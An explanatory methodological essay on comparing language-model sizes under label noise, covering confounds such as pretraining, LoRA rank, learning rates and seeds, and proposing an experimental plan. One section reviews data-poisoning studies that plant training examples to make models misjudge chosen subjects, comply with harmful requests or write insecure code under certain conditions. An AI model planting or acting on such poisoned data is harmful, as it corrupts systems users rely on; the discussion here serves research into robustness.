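Researchers who study label noise in language models usually download released models of several sizes rather than train their own from scratch. They fine-tune each one (train it further on a small dataset for a particular task) with some wrong labels and compare the results. The experimenter controls only the fine-tuning, and the developers may have trained each size differently before release.

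### What a model learned beforehand

Pretraining can act like a supply of extra correct labels. Suppose a model classifies a certain kind of review by majority vote among nine labelled examples, each mislabelled with probability 0.4. The model is wrong when at least five of the nine labels are wrong, which happens 27% of the time. A second model uses the same rule, but its pretraining adds four correct votes. It is wrong only when at least seven of the nine labels are wrong, which happens 2.5% of the time.

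With clean labels, neither model makes mistakes. Noise therefore lowers the first model's accuracy by 27 points and the second's by 2.5, although the example doesn't specify their sizes. If the second model were larger, a study could easily attribute its advantage to size.

| Difference between released models | How it can look like an effect of size |
|---|---|
| Amount of pretraining text | The larger model may resist wrong labels because it trained on more text |
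| Mixture of data | A model that trained on more French starts ahead on French tasks |
| Distillation (training a model to imitate a larger one's predictions) | If a developer distils only the small sizes, size and training method change together |
| Instruction tuning (training to follow requests) | A tuned model may already know the answer format, or may copy wrong answers more readily |
| Prior exposure to the task | A model may have met the original, correct labels during pretraining |
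| Starting accuracy | A model that starts higher has more accuracy to lose |

Instruction tuning alone can have a large effect on robustness to corrupted training data. Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, fine-tuned 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. In one test, they reversed the character order in a quarter of the training answers. The base version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 then reached 47% accuracy, while the instruction-tuned version reached 0.25%. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the instruction-tuned version did slightly better than the base version, so an experimenter can't correct for instruction tuning by adding a constant.

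### Sizes within one family

A model family is a set of models that a developer releases under one name, usually with similar architectures and data. Comparing models within a family removes many differences other than size, but not all. The developer may have distilled some sizes, tuned each size separately, or trained the larger ones on more text.

Models of different sizes pretrained on the same data still differ in the number of training tokens per parameter. The research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order. Each model processed about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 4,300 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Equalizing this ratio would have required training each size on a different amount of text.

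Identical data and order are still valuable, because each sentence then appears equally often and at the same point in training for every model size. If a larger model has memorized a sentence better, that is because of its size and not a different dataset.

EleutherAI also released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. An experimenter could match starting accuracy by comparing an early checkpoint of a large model with a late one of a small model. However, larger models learn more from the same text, so starting accuracy is partly a mediator, and matching it removes part of the effect of size. The early checkpoint would also come from partway through its learning rate schedule.

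### Low-rank fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) saves memory by freezing them and training a small addition to some of the layers, called an adapter. For a layer with a d × d weight matrix W, the new matrix is

W + (α/r)BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The rank r limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets its scale. QLoRA is a version that also stores the frozen weights at lower precision.

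The adapter trains 2rd weights instead of d², so the trainable share is

2rd/d² = 2r/d.

| Layer width d | Trainable weights at rank 16 | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 3.1% |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.8% |

At the same rank, the wider layer has four times as many trainable weights as the narrower one, but they make up only a quarter as large a share of the layer's weights. The wider layer would need a rank of 64 to match the narrower layer's share, or a rank of 4 to match its number of trainable weights. It is not obvious whether the share or the number matters for memorizing wrong labels, so a comparison of sizes should try more than one rank.

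Mixing full and low-rank fine-tuning can confound a comparison of model sizes. According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), earlier work found that low-rank and similar methods were generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20% to 60%, and attributed this to their limited capacity to memorize. An experimenter who fully fine-tunes a small model but uses LoRA for a large one because of memory limits may therefore make the large model look more robust.

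Two runs with the same learning rate can train at different effective speeds. A rate that suits full fine-tuning may be too low for an adapter, and the factor α/r also changes how strongly an update affects the model.

### Planted patterns and random errors

Much of the evidence on how size affects pretrained models comes from targeted poisoning, where someone plants training examples to teach a model a particular behaviour. As with the backdoors in an earlier section, these experiments don't measure robustness to random label noise, because random errors lack the shared pattern of planted examples. A larger model could be more vulnerable to planted patterns but less so to random errors.

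Three poisoning studies compare models of several sizes. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) taught models to misjudge texts that mention a chosen subject. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) measured how readily models learned harmful or biased behaviour. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) corrupted preference data, the records of which of two answers people prefer.

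The table compares the designs of these studies with those of the two fine-tuning studies already mentioned.

| Study | Same for every model | Main explanations left besides size |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Family, data, epochs, learning rate | The common learning rate may suit some sizes better |
| Bowen and colleagues | Data, epochs, learning rate, usual adapter rank | Skill at writing convincing answers, distillation, trainable share |
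| Fu and colleagues | Data, epochs, learning rate, adapter rank | Prior exposure to the planted subjects, starting quality, trainable share |
| Scaria and colleagues | Data, epochs, learning rate | Starting accuracy, a learning rate that may suit some sizes better |
| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* | Data, noise rates | Family, pretraining, fine-tuning method, batch size, learning rate, sometimes epochs |

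### Faster learning of planted patterns

Wan and colleagues used models from one family with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. They trained each for ten epochs on about 5,000 examples, including 100 planted ones. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of negative test texts about the chosen subject as positive, more than twice the rate of the smallest model. The 11-billion-parameter model had a similar error rate, but both rates were so close to 100% that the experiment could not have shown much difference between them.

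Larger models also needed fewer training iterations to reach a given misclassification rate. The 3-billion-parameter model's rate was 21.4% after two epochs and 92.8% after ten, so the size of the gap depends heavily on when training stops. Stopping after two epochs lowered ordinary validation accuracy by only 4.5%.

The learning rate had a similar effect. When Wan and colleagues cut it to a tenth, the 3-billion-parameter model's misclassification rate after ten epochs fell to 29.9%, below the roughly 40% that Bowen and colleagues attribute to the 770-million-parameter model at the ordinary learning rate. A poorly matched learning rate could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the two sizes. The experiment does not show that this happened, because it did not include several learning rates at each size.

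Bowen and colleagues covered a wider range, with 24 models from eight families and 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model with QLoRA for five epochs on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. After each epoch, they scored the model's behaviour and subtracted its score before fine-tuning. They then fitted a regression of the form

change in score = family term + poisoning-rate term + β × log(number of parameters).

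The family term controls for anything that all models in a family share, such as a common data mixture, so the estimate of β comes from differences between sizes within families. Other differences between those sizes, such as distilling only the small models, can still confound the estimate.

| Behaviour learned | β after epoch 1 | β after epoch 3 | β after epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.037 (p = 0.033) | 0.056 (p = 0.003) | 0.063 (p = 0.001) |
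| Political bias | 0.021 (p = 0.402) | 0.035 (p = 0.081) | 0.040 (p = 0.022) |
| Writing insecure code in certain circumstances | 0.017 (p = 0.175) | 0.028 (p = 0.065) | 0.024 (p = 0.129) |

If the logarithm is natural, multiplying the number of parameters by ten raises the first score by 0.063 × 2.3 = 0.14 after five epochs, on a scale where 1 is the most harmful. The trend for political bias became statistically significant only in the fourth epoch, but this is weak evidence that the effect of size grew during training. The coefficient rose by only 0.019, which is less than its standard error after the first epoch (0.025). The learning rate also fell to zero over the five epochs, so the earlier scores were measured before the learning-rate schedule had finished.

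The score may rise with model size even if compliance does not, because it rewards answers that are specific and convincing as well as harmful, and larger models generally write better answers. If two models each comply with half of the harmful requests, but the small model's answers average 0.6 and the large model's average 0.8, their overall scores are 0.3 and 0.4. Reporting compliance and answer quality separately would show how much of the trend comes from each.

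The baseline is another concern. Bowen and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. Subtracting the score of a copy fine-tuned on clean data, instead of the model's own score from before fine-tuning, would remove this effect from the result. This seems feasible, since they did train models without any harmful examples.

### The direction depends on the family and the outcome

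In Bowen and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 2 seemed to go against the trend, with larger versions learning harmful behaviour less than smaller ones did. The researchers singled out Gemma 2 after seeing the results, and the lowest of eight family estimates is likely to be low partly by chance. They therefore used a statistical model that pulls each family's estimate towards the average, with a stronger pull on noisier estimates.

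After this correction, Gemma 2's β at the fifth epoch was −0.063 for harmful requests and −0.141 for political bias, each with at least a 96% probability that the true value was negative. For insecure code, β was −0.011, with a 64% probability that the true value was negative. The evidence for a reversal is therefore good for two of the three behaviours.

Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain the reversal. They also note that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was more vulnerable than other models of similar size, so the reversal may reflect an unusually fragile small model rather than an unusually robust large one. Without Gemma 2, the relationship with size was significant for every behaviour and epoch, except for insecure code after the first epoch. This is a useful check, but dropping the family that least fits the trend after seeing the results is bound to make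 the trend look stronger.

Which model size is more robust can also depend on the kind of harm. In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to disrupt every task whenever a text mentioned the chosen subject. Performance fell by an average of 36.9 points for the 770-million-parameter model and 25.0 for the 11-billion one, so the larger model was more robust this time, although both came from the same family as before. In a related set of runs, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points between repeats when 18 tasks were poisoned, but only from 42.9 to 46.0 when 36 were. A single run per size may therefore be nearly useless in some settings, even if it is enough in others.

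Fu and colleagues tested 22 models and trained a copy of each on clean data in the same way, so their results measure the harm from poisoning more directly. All the models got one epoch of preference training with rank-16 adapters. One attack made models mention a chosen name or topic more often, and the other lowered the quality of their answers. The table shows the average success of each attack, in points, for the smallest and largest models tested in each of six families.

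| Family and sizes | Added mentions | Lower quality |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1B to 7B | 9.7 to 15.0 | 13.1 to 17.3 |
| Qwen 1.5, 4B to 14B | 36.8 to 81.9 | 24.5 to 28.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 32B | 8.0 to 54.0 | 16.3 to 33.5 |
| Gemma 2, 2B to 9B | 10.6 to 8.9 | 20.1 to 24.9 |
| Yi 1.5, 6B to 9B | 2.3 to 0.7 | 24.1 to 26.9 |
| Llama 2, 7B to 13B | 66.9 to 12.0 | 20.2 to 24.0 |

Larger models lost more quality in all six families but added more mentions in only three. Starting quality may partly explain the larger quality losses, because a model that gives better answers after clean training has more quality to lose.

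For added mentions, the effect of model size depends heavily on the topic. Between the 1-billion and 7-billion OLMo models, success fell from 35.6 to 6.4 points for immigration but rose from 2.1 to 39.2 for Donald Trump. An experiment on only one topic could therefore have shown success either falling or rising with size. Fu and colleagues suspect that success depends on how often a clean model already mentions the topic, which probably depends on the model's pretraining data.

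### Wrong labels in ordinary fine-tuning

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* is closer to the usual label-noise experiment. It reports the accuracy of three models fine-tuned to classify reviews as positive or negative, with up to 40% of the training labels flipped.

| Model | Parameters | Clean labels | 20% noise | 30% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
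| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

At 40% noise, the largest model lost the least accuracy (9 points) and the middle one lost the most (37 points). At 20%, the smallest model lost the least. The table does not show a steady trend with size, although the paper concludes that noise affected smaller models more on this task.

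Nearly everything else also differed between the models. GPT-2 got full fine-tuning, while Qwen2 and Llama 2 got QLoRA with different ranks. All three trained for three epochs on 10,000 reviews, but GPT-2 had a batch size of 32 and got about 940 weight updates, Qwen2 had a batch size of 80 and got about 375, and Llama 2 had a batch size of 16 and got about 1,875. Llama 2 also had twice the learning rate of the others. On translation, the number of epochs varied too, from 3 for Qwen2 to 30 for GPT-2.

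Accuracy varied even more between random seeds. With 40% noise, Llama 2 reached 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2% accuracy in three further runs that differed only in the seed. The average including the original run is 73%, about 21 points below clean training. GPT-2 lost 16 points in its single run, so averaging over Llama 2's seeds reverses the order of the smallest and largest models. Most of that change comes from the 27.2% run, and GPT-2 might also vary between seeds, so it is unclear from these data which model is more robust.

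The paper does check whether the fine-tuning method matters. At 40% noise, GPT-2 reached 75.5% with full fine-tuning and 73.9% with LoRA. The paper concludes that the choice between them does not confound its results, but this seems too strong, because the check covers only one model on one task and does not address learning rate, batch size or pretraining.

In the same check, GPT-2 scored 75.5% when the experimenters flipped the labels of especially influential examples, but 82.3% when they chose examples at random. The first figure matches its score in the main results, which suggests that the flips there were not random. With random flips, GPT-2 would have lost 9 points, the same as Llama 2 in its original run. The comparison is fair only if the experimenters chose which labels to flip in the same way for both models.

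The other two tasks also show why starting performance matters. On translation, GPT-2 fell from 5.1 to 1.8 on a standard 100-point scale as noise rose to 40%, and Llama 2 fell from 52.0 to 50.4. GPT-2 lost about 64% of its score and Llama 2 about 3%, but GPT-2 could barely translate to begin with. On question answering, GPT-2 lost 4 points from a starting score of 36, and Llama 2 lost 12 from 86.

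Starting accuracy is also easy to mismeasure. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 got only 1.1% on the two-class review task, where guessing would give about 50%. It probably did not produce answers in the expected format, so the score is weak evidence of whether it could recognize a positive review. A linear probe or a prompt with a few examples would measure this better.

### Consistently wrong answers

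Scaria and colleagues trained every model the same way, for five epochs on 11,265 questions with a learning rate of 0.000003. They replaced between 25% and 100% of the training answers. In one version, the new answers followed the requested format but contradicted the question's specific requirements. Larger models learned to give such answers more reliably, which they call a "capability curse".

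Writing a well-formed but contradictory answer takes some skill, so a small model may be unable to learn the pattern. The learning rate, which was the same for every size, may also have been too low for some sizes. Either problem would make small models look more robust even if they are not good at ignoring errors.

Differences in starting accuracy also complicate the comparison. Before this training, the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 had an accuracy of 42%, and Phi-4 Mini, one of the largest models, had 97%. If both fell to 25%, Gemma 3 would lose 17 points and Phi-4 Mini would lose 72. Scaria and colleagues found that the best models had the largest drops, but a model that starts with low accuracy has fewer points to lose.

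They measured these drops from the released models and had no clean-label controls, so the drops also include the effect of fine-tuning itself.

Another version paired questions with the answers to unrelated questions. This is closer to random label noise, because the wrong answer to one question does not help predict the wrong answer to another. With a quarter of the answers replaced, the models still averaged about 80% accuracy, and most models learned to give irrelevant answers only when all the training answers were irrelevant. Model size had its clearest effect with the contradictory answers, which follow a rule that a capable model can learn.

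A third version reversed the order of the words in the answers. Scaria and colleagues restored the normal order before scoring and found that accuracy in the Qwen 2.5 family rose from 19.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 3 billion. The larger model kept more useful knowledge while learning the reversed format. Whether larger models look more or less robust in this study therefore depends on the kind of corruption.

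### Large models trained on a small model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model to label examples and then fine-tuned larger models on those labels. The small model's mistakes are structured label noise, since it tends to fail on particular kinds of examples. The larger models were usually more accurate than the small one, so they did not copy all of its mistakes.

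For a task with two classes, the student's accuracy depends on how closely it copies the supervisor. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy, c the fraction of its correct labels that the student reproduces, and e the fraction of its errors that the student reproduces. Then

student accuracy = ac + (1 − a)(1 − e).

Suppose the supervisor is 70% accurate and the student reproduces 95% of its correct labels. If the student copies 60% of the errors, its accuracy is 78.5%. If it copies 90% of them, its accuracy is 69.5%, slightly below the supervisor's.

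Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied a smaller share of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even though all were trained to imitate its labels. We would expect the opposite if larger models simply memorized more.

The result depends on when training stops. Longer training usually makes a student agree more with both the correct labels and the errors. According to the formula, this helps only if

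a × increase in c > (1 − a) × increase in e.

With a 70%-accurate supervisor, training starts to hurt the student once its agreement with the supervisor's errors rises more than 2.3 times as fast as its agreement with the correct labels. Burns and colleagues saw strong students begin to overfit in this way, sometimes within a single epoch. Stopping training when the student scored best against correct labels improved the results.

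They summarize performance as the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

(student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor).

The denominator includes a clean-label control for each student, which is a strength of the design. But the ratio can disagree with other measures of robustness. In this invented example, the supervisor is 60% accurate.

| | Small student | Large student |
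|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct labels | 70% | 90% |
| Trained on the supervisor's labels | 66% | 75% |
| Points lost | 4 | 15 |
| Share of possible improvement | 60% | 50% |

The large student is 9 points more accurate, but it loses more points and achieves a smaller share of its possible improvement.

Pretraining could instead explain the students' success. Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4, and the larger ones were pretrained with more compute. A student that learned much of the task during pretraining may need the labels mainly to identify the task, and can then avoid learning many of their errors. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data may have included similar tasks.

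Researchers at EleutherAI later repeated the experiment with public models and also found that strong students tended to beat their supervisors. The small supervisor was a Qwen 1.5 model and the large student was a Llama 3 model, so the two differed in pretraining data as well as size.

To help separate the effect of the number of errors from that of their structure, the experimenter could also give each student a second set of labels with the same number of errors placed at random. If larger students did better only with the supervisor's labels, their advantage would come from how they handle structured errors and would not show that they are more robust to label noise in general.

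## Designing and analysing the comparison

An experimenter who changes the number of parameters cannot keep unique examples, epochs and compute all fixed. They have to decide which of these to match, and that decision determines which question they can answer.

| Design | Fixed across sizes | Has to vary | Question answered | False conclusion to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch-matched | Unique examples and epochs | Compute, stage of memorization | Which size is better with this dataset and recipe? | "Large networks cannot cope with noise", when they had only trained past their best epoch |
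| Compute-matched | Training compute | Epochs or unique examples | Which size makes better use of this budget? | "Size protects against memorization", when the large network made fewer passes |
| Fit-matched | Training error, or the fraction of wrong labels fitted | Epochs and compute | Does size matter apart from how much noise the network has fitted? | "Size makes no difference", when it acts through faster fitting |
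| Single-pass | One epoch, usually on the same examples | Compute | Which size learns better from fresh noisy examples? | "Large networks do not memorize wrong labels", when no label came up twice |
| Tuned per size | Dataset and tuning rule | Learning rate, regularization, stopping time | How well can each size do? | "Size itself protects", when the settings chosen for the large network did |

The designs can overlap. For example, an experimenter can tune each size separately within a fixed compute budget. If the claim is about robustness, every design needs a clean-label control at each size.

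### Ten million against a hundred million parameters

Suppose a network with 10 million parameters trains for 200 epochs on 50,000 images, 20% of them mislabelled. An experimenter wants to compare it with a network of the same design that has 100 million parameters. These are some of the options, with compute measured relative to the small network's run:

| Run | Unique images | Epochs | Images processed | Compute |
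|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 50,000 | 200 | 10 million | 1 |
| Large, same epochs | 50,000 | 200 | 10 million | 10 |
| Large, same compute, fewer epochs | 50,000 | 20 | 1 million | 1 |
| Large, same compute, fewer images | 5,000 | 200 | 1 million | 1 |
| Small, trained longer | 50,000 | 2,000 | 100 million | 10 |
| Ten small networks | 50,000 | 200 each | 100 million | 10 |

If both networks train for 200 epochs, the large one uses ten times as much compute. Matching compute on the full dataset reduces the large network's training to 20 epochs, so it trains on each wrong label 20 times instead of 200.

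Now suppose the experimenter matches compute and finds that the large network has fitted 10% of the wrong labels and the small one 40%. It is tempting to conclude that size protects against memorization. Two further runs would show whether it does. Here are invented results for all four:

| Wrong labels fitted | 20 epochs | 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 2% | 40% |
| Large network | 10% | 100% |

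The compute-matched comparison uses only the large network's 10% and the small network's 40%. The difference of −30 points splits into an effect of size and an effect of training length:

10 − 40 = (10 − 2) + (2 − 40) = 8 − 38.

At 20 epochs, the larger network has memorized 8 points more. The shorter training accounts for a drop of 38 points, which hides this. Measuring the effect of size at 200 epochs instead gives

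10 − 40 = (100 − 40) + (10 − 100) = 60 − 90.

The two splits give different estimates of the effect of network size, because that effect depends on training length, but in both the larger network memorizes more. The compute-matched runs alone could not have shown this, because they would have looked the same if the small network had fitted 30% of the wrong labels after 20 epochs. In that case, the large network's size really would have reduced its memorization.

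The compute-matched result is still useful to someone limited to that much compute. But 200 epochs may be too many for the small network. If its test error is lowest at epoch 80, training should stop there and leave 60% of the budget unused. A fair comparison at a fixed budget therefore treats the budget as an upper limit and trains each size for its own best length within it.

The method in the last row of the first table is less common but worth considering, because it matches the large network's compute without changing the number of epochs or unique images. The experimenter trains ten small networks from different starting weights and averages their outputs. When Kim and colleagues tried this with language models on a limited amount of correct text, three 300-million-parameter models together reached a lower loss than the researchers predicted for a single model of any size. If ten small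 networks did as well as one large network under label noise, this would suggest that the large network's advantage comes from its extra compute or total number of parameters, and doesn't depend on having all the parameters in one network.

### What fit-matching removes

In a fit-matched design, the experimenter stops every network once it has fitted the same share of the wrong labels. In the example, a limit of 40% would stop the small network at epoch 200 and the large one perhaps at epoch 40. If their test errors are then equal, any effect of size on test error comes through the amount of memorization.

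That would not make size harmless. Liu and Lu found that larger networks can fit wrong labels faster, and the fit-matched design removes this part of the effect.

Matching on training error has a further problem, because two networks can make equally many training errors and differ in how much noise they have fitted. At 20% noise, both of these networks have a training error of 15%:

| | Correct labels fitted | Wrong labels fitted | Training error |
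|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 100% | 25% | 0% + 15% = 15% |
| Network B | 95% | 45% | 4% + 11% = 15% |

It is therefore better to match on the fraction of wrong labels fitted, although this measure also needs a correction. A network sometimes gives the wrong label by chance, simply because it misclassified the image, and a weaker network does this more often. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, correct for it with

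corrected fraction = (fraction fitted − chance level) / (1 − chance level).

They estimate the chance level from how often the network gives each answer to training images of each true class. With symmetric noise and ten classes, it is roughly the error rate the network would have without memorization, divided by nine. Suppose this error rate is 45% for a small network and 18% for a large one, and the experimenter stops both when they have fitted 10% of the wrong labels. The chance levels are 5% and 2%, so the corrected fractions are 5.3% and 8.2%. The large network has memorized about 1.5 times as much as the small one, although both fitted the same fraction of wrong labels. The correction matters less later in training, when the fractions are much higher than chance.

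### Tuning can be the cause

Tuning each size separately avoids handicapping a network with unsuitable settings, but the settings then differ between sizes. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters on student essays, stopped training each at its lowest validation loss, and measured how strongly each had memorized personal details such as phone numbers.

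At each of three learning rates, the largest of the three models, with 1 billion parameters, memorized the most. But when the two smaller models were trained at a learning rate of 0.0001 and the largest at 0.00001, the largest memorized less than the smallest. The paper says that this comparison, which makes large models look safer, "compares rates, not sizes". Matching the models on training loss would not have removed the problem, because in separate runs with small models, a higher learning rate led to more memorization even at the same training loss.

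Their models memorized true details rather than wrong labels, but the effects of size and learning rate could easily be confused in a study of label noise too. If large networks work best at a low learning rate, a practitioner who tunes them will get that benefit, so it is fair to report. To find out whether size or learning rate is responsible, the experimenter also has to run every size at the same few learning rates.

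### A precedent from language-model scaling

In one important comparison of model sizes, researchers have already had to work out why two papers disagreed about how the best size of a language model grows with compute. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) reported that it grows as compute to the power 0.73, or 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size, while Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) reported a power of 0.5.

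Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected its method step by step. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in over 900 runs. These are the exponents on one of their two datasets:

| Method | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 method | 0.84 |
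| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also matching the warm-up to model size | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, without the decay | 0.50 |

The three large corrections have something in common. In each case, the 2020 method treated every size in the same way, and this distorted the results of small models most:

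- Leaving out the last layer underestimated compute by about 10% for the largest models and 90% for the smallest, so small models looked cheaper than they were.
- Every model had the same warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. It lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which was longer than some small models should have trained in total.
- Every model had the same large batch size, so small models trained for the best length made only a few hundred weight updates.

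A label-noise study can easily repeat the second mistake. In the earlier example, a five-epoch warm-up is 2.5% of the small network's 200 epochs but 25% of the large network's 20.

Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that learning rate decay affected the exponent, but correcting it barely changed the exponent, although it lowered the loss substantially. A setting can therefore greatly affect performance without confounding a comparison of sizes, provided that it does not change which size does best. Researchers can only find out whether it does by varying the setting.

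The corrections in the table were made in one order, so the share assigned to each could depend on that order. Optimizer tuning allows a partial check. It lowered the exponent by about 0.11 when it came last, and by about 0.12 when Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer without the corrections to the compute count and warm-up. The order therefore seems to make little difference, at least for tuning. None of these experiments involved wrong labels or many epochs, so they show how a size comparison can go wrong but not how large the errors are under label noise.

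*(MIS)FITTING*, a later survey of scaling-law research (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), reports that Porian and colleagues identified learning rate decay as one of the most important causes, but they found nearly the opposite.

The same problem has occurred in particle physics, where an earlier study of jet classifiers found an exponent of only 0.10, meaning that extra compute should go almost entirely into more data. With larger datasets and settings tuned for each run, *How to scale your HEP ML models* finds values between 0.49 and 0.55. It recommends comparing architectures by fixing the limit on one resource and optimising everything else. The resource could be compute, energy, processor time or the number of unique examples, and the choice may affect the ranking. In most label-noise studies the dataset is fixed, so the number of unique examples is the natural choice.

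### A plan that separates the effects

The following procedure varies the main confounds separately, so that the experimenter can estimate the effect of each.

1. **Fix the question.** Decide whether it concerns a fixed recipe, a fixed budget or the best that each size can do. Choose the measure of harm and the stopping rule before seeing any results.
2. **Cross size with noise.** Train every size at every noise rate, including 0%.
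3. **Vary training length and dataset size separately.** Train every combination of size and noise for several numbers of epochs and on several numbers of unique examples.
4. **Tune each size.** Choose the learning rate and weight decay by the same rule for every size, and repeat the search for each noise rate and dataset size.
5. **Repeat with new seeds.** Use the same number of seeds for every size.
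6. **Report whole curves.** Record clean test error, and training accuracy on correct and wrong labels, throughout training.

Writing the hypotheses down in advance lets readers see how many of them failed. Baygorrea and Gomes specified ten, with criteria for judging them, before their main runs. The results supported five and did not support four, and the remaining one turned out to be untestable with their procedure.

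For the third step, the smaller datasets should be subsets of the larger ones. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) built its datasets this way and kept the same random labels on shared images. This avoids the random variation that would come from drawing images and labels separately for each dataset. The effects still overlap somewhat, because changing dataset size also changes the number of parameters per example.

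Varying the dataset size is worthwhile because the effect of model size can depend on it. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 20 medical cases, their memorization score (0 for chance, 1 for perfect recognition of training cases) rose from about 0.3 at 70 million parameters to about 0.8 at 410 million. With 2,000 cases, the score stayed low up to 410 million parameters and rose only in the two largest models. A study limited to models of up to 410 million parameters would therefore have found a strong effect of model size on the smaller dataset and almost none on the larger one. However, each result comes from a single run, and the score on 20 cases is imprecise.

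Tuning once per model size is not enough if the dataset also changes. Lovelace and colleagues found that the best weight decay is higher with more compute and with less unique data. When data was abundant, strong weight decay did worse at every compute budget. Any single value will therefore suit some combinations of size and data better than others.

Extra seeds should go to every model size. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* added runs only for the larger model, which left its comparison unresolved.

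With whole curves, the experimenter can use one set of runs to compare the sizes at the same epoch, at the same compute or at the same fraction of wrong labels fitted. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) uses a version of this approach for networks with and without a layer that rescales their internal values. It groups checkpoints by training budget and compares the memorization of corrupted labels within each group. Checkpoints from unfinished learning rate schedules remain a problem, so the most important comparisons need completed runs.

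### What the plan costs

Suppose the experimenter uses five sizes, four noise rates and three dataset sizes, with eight tuning runs and five final seeds for each combination:

5 × 4 × 3 × (8 + 5) = 780 runs.

Repeating all 780 runs at four training lengths takes 3,120 runs. With lengths of 25, 50, 100 and 200 epochs, which total 375 epochs, the full plan has four times as many runs but takes only about 1.9 times as much compute as 780 runs of 200 epochs each.

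Model size affects total compute more. If each network has four times as many parameters as the next smaller one, the compute per run is in the ratio 1:4:16:64:256, and the largest network uses 75% of the total. Dropping it would save that compute but remove the size at which a final ascent is most likely to appear.

Tuning accounts for 480 of the 780 runs, which is not an unusual share. Porian and colleagues' search for good settings took more compute than either of the two experiments in which they used the results. They concluded that they could have found similar settings with models of at most 57 million parameters, using about 7% of the compute. For label noise, it may likewise be possible to tune the smaller networks, extrapolate the trend and check a few settings at the largest size. The check is essential because the trend could change where networks start to interpolate.

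A reduced plan could use three sizes, three noise rates (0%, 20% and 40%) and two dataset sizes, with six tuning runs and three seeds:

3 × 3 × 2 × (6 + 3) = 162 runs.

The experimenter can get four training lengths from each final run by keeping the learning rate constant and cooling down a copy of the network at 25, 50, 100 and 200 epochs, as Bryant and Liu did at their own checkpoints. If each cooldown lasts a tenth as long as the training before it, the four add about 19% to the compute for a run. The plan needs about a twentieth as many runs as the full one.

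With only three model sizes, the reduced plan can show that error rises and then falls, but it can also miss a peak entirely. Early stopping does not remove this risk. *How to scale your HEP ML models* reports that on small datasets, the best early-stopped loss still rose and fell again as models grew, even without added label noise. Two dataset sizes show the direction of a trend but not whether it levels off. Because the plan tunes the settings at one training length, it also favours networks that do best near that length.

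Fewer seeds also make the size-by-noise interaction less precise. For two sizes and two noise rates, the interaction combines four averages. If the error varies between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and each average uses n seeds, the standard error of the interaction is

√(4σ²/n) = 2σ/√n.

With σ = 0.5 percentage points, this standard error is 0.45 points for five seeds and 0.58 for three. The 95% intervals are about ±0.9 and ±1.3 points, the second being wider partly because three seeds give a poorer estimate of σ. An interaction of one point would be barely detectable in the full plan and would usually be missed in the reduced one. A regression over all the combinations is more precise, as long as its form is roughly right.

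### Estimating the size-by-noise interaction

The regression uses the final runs only, because the experimenter selected settings on the tuning runs. Define four variables:

- S = log₁₀(parameters / 10 million), which is 0 for the 10-million-parameter network and 1 for the 100-million one
- P = noise rate / 20%
- T = log₂(epochs / 50), which is 0 at 50 epochs and 2 at 200
- D = log₂(unique examples / 50,000), which is 0 at 50,000 examples and −2 at 12,500

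The model for clean test error, in percentage points, is

error = a + (separate terms for S, P, T and D) + (terms for ST, SD, PT, PD and TD) + iSP + jSPT + kSPD.

The coefficient i is the size-by-noise interaction when T and D are both zero. The other two letters, j and k, show how it changes with training length and dataset size. At any other point in the plan, the interaction for 20% noise and a tenfold difference in size is

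i + jT + kD.

Here is some invented output:

| Term | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| S | −4.0 | −4.6 to −3.4 |
| P | 6.0 | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| PT | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| PD | −0.5 | −0.9 to −0.1 |
| SP | −1.0 | −1.7 to −0.3 |
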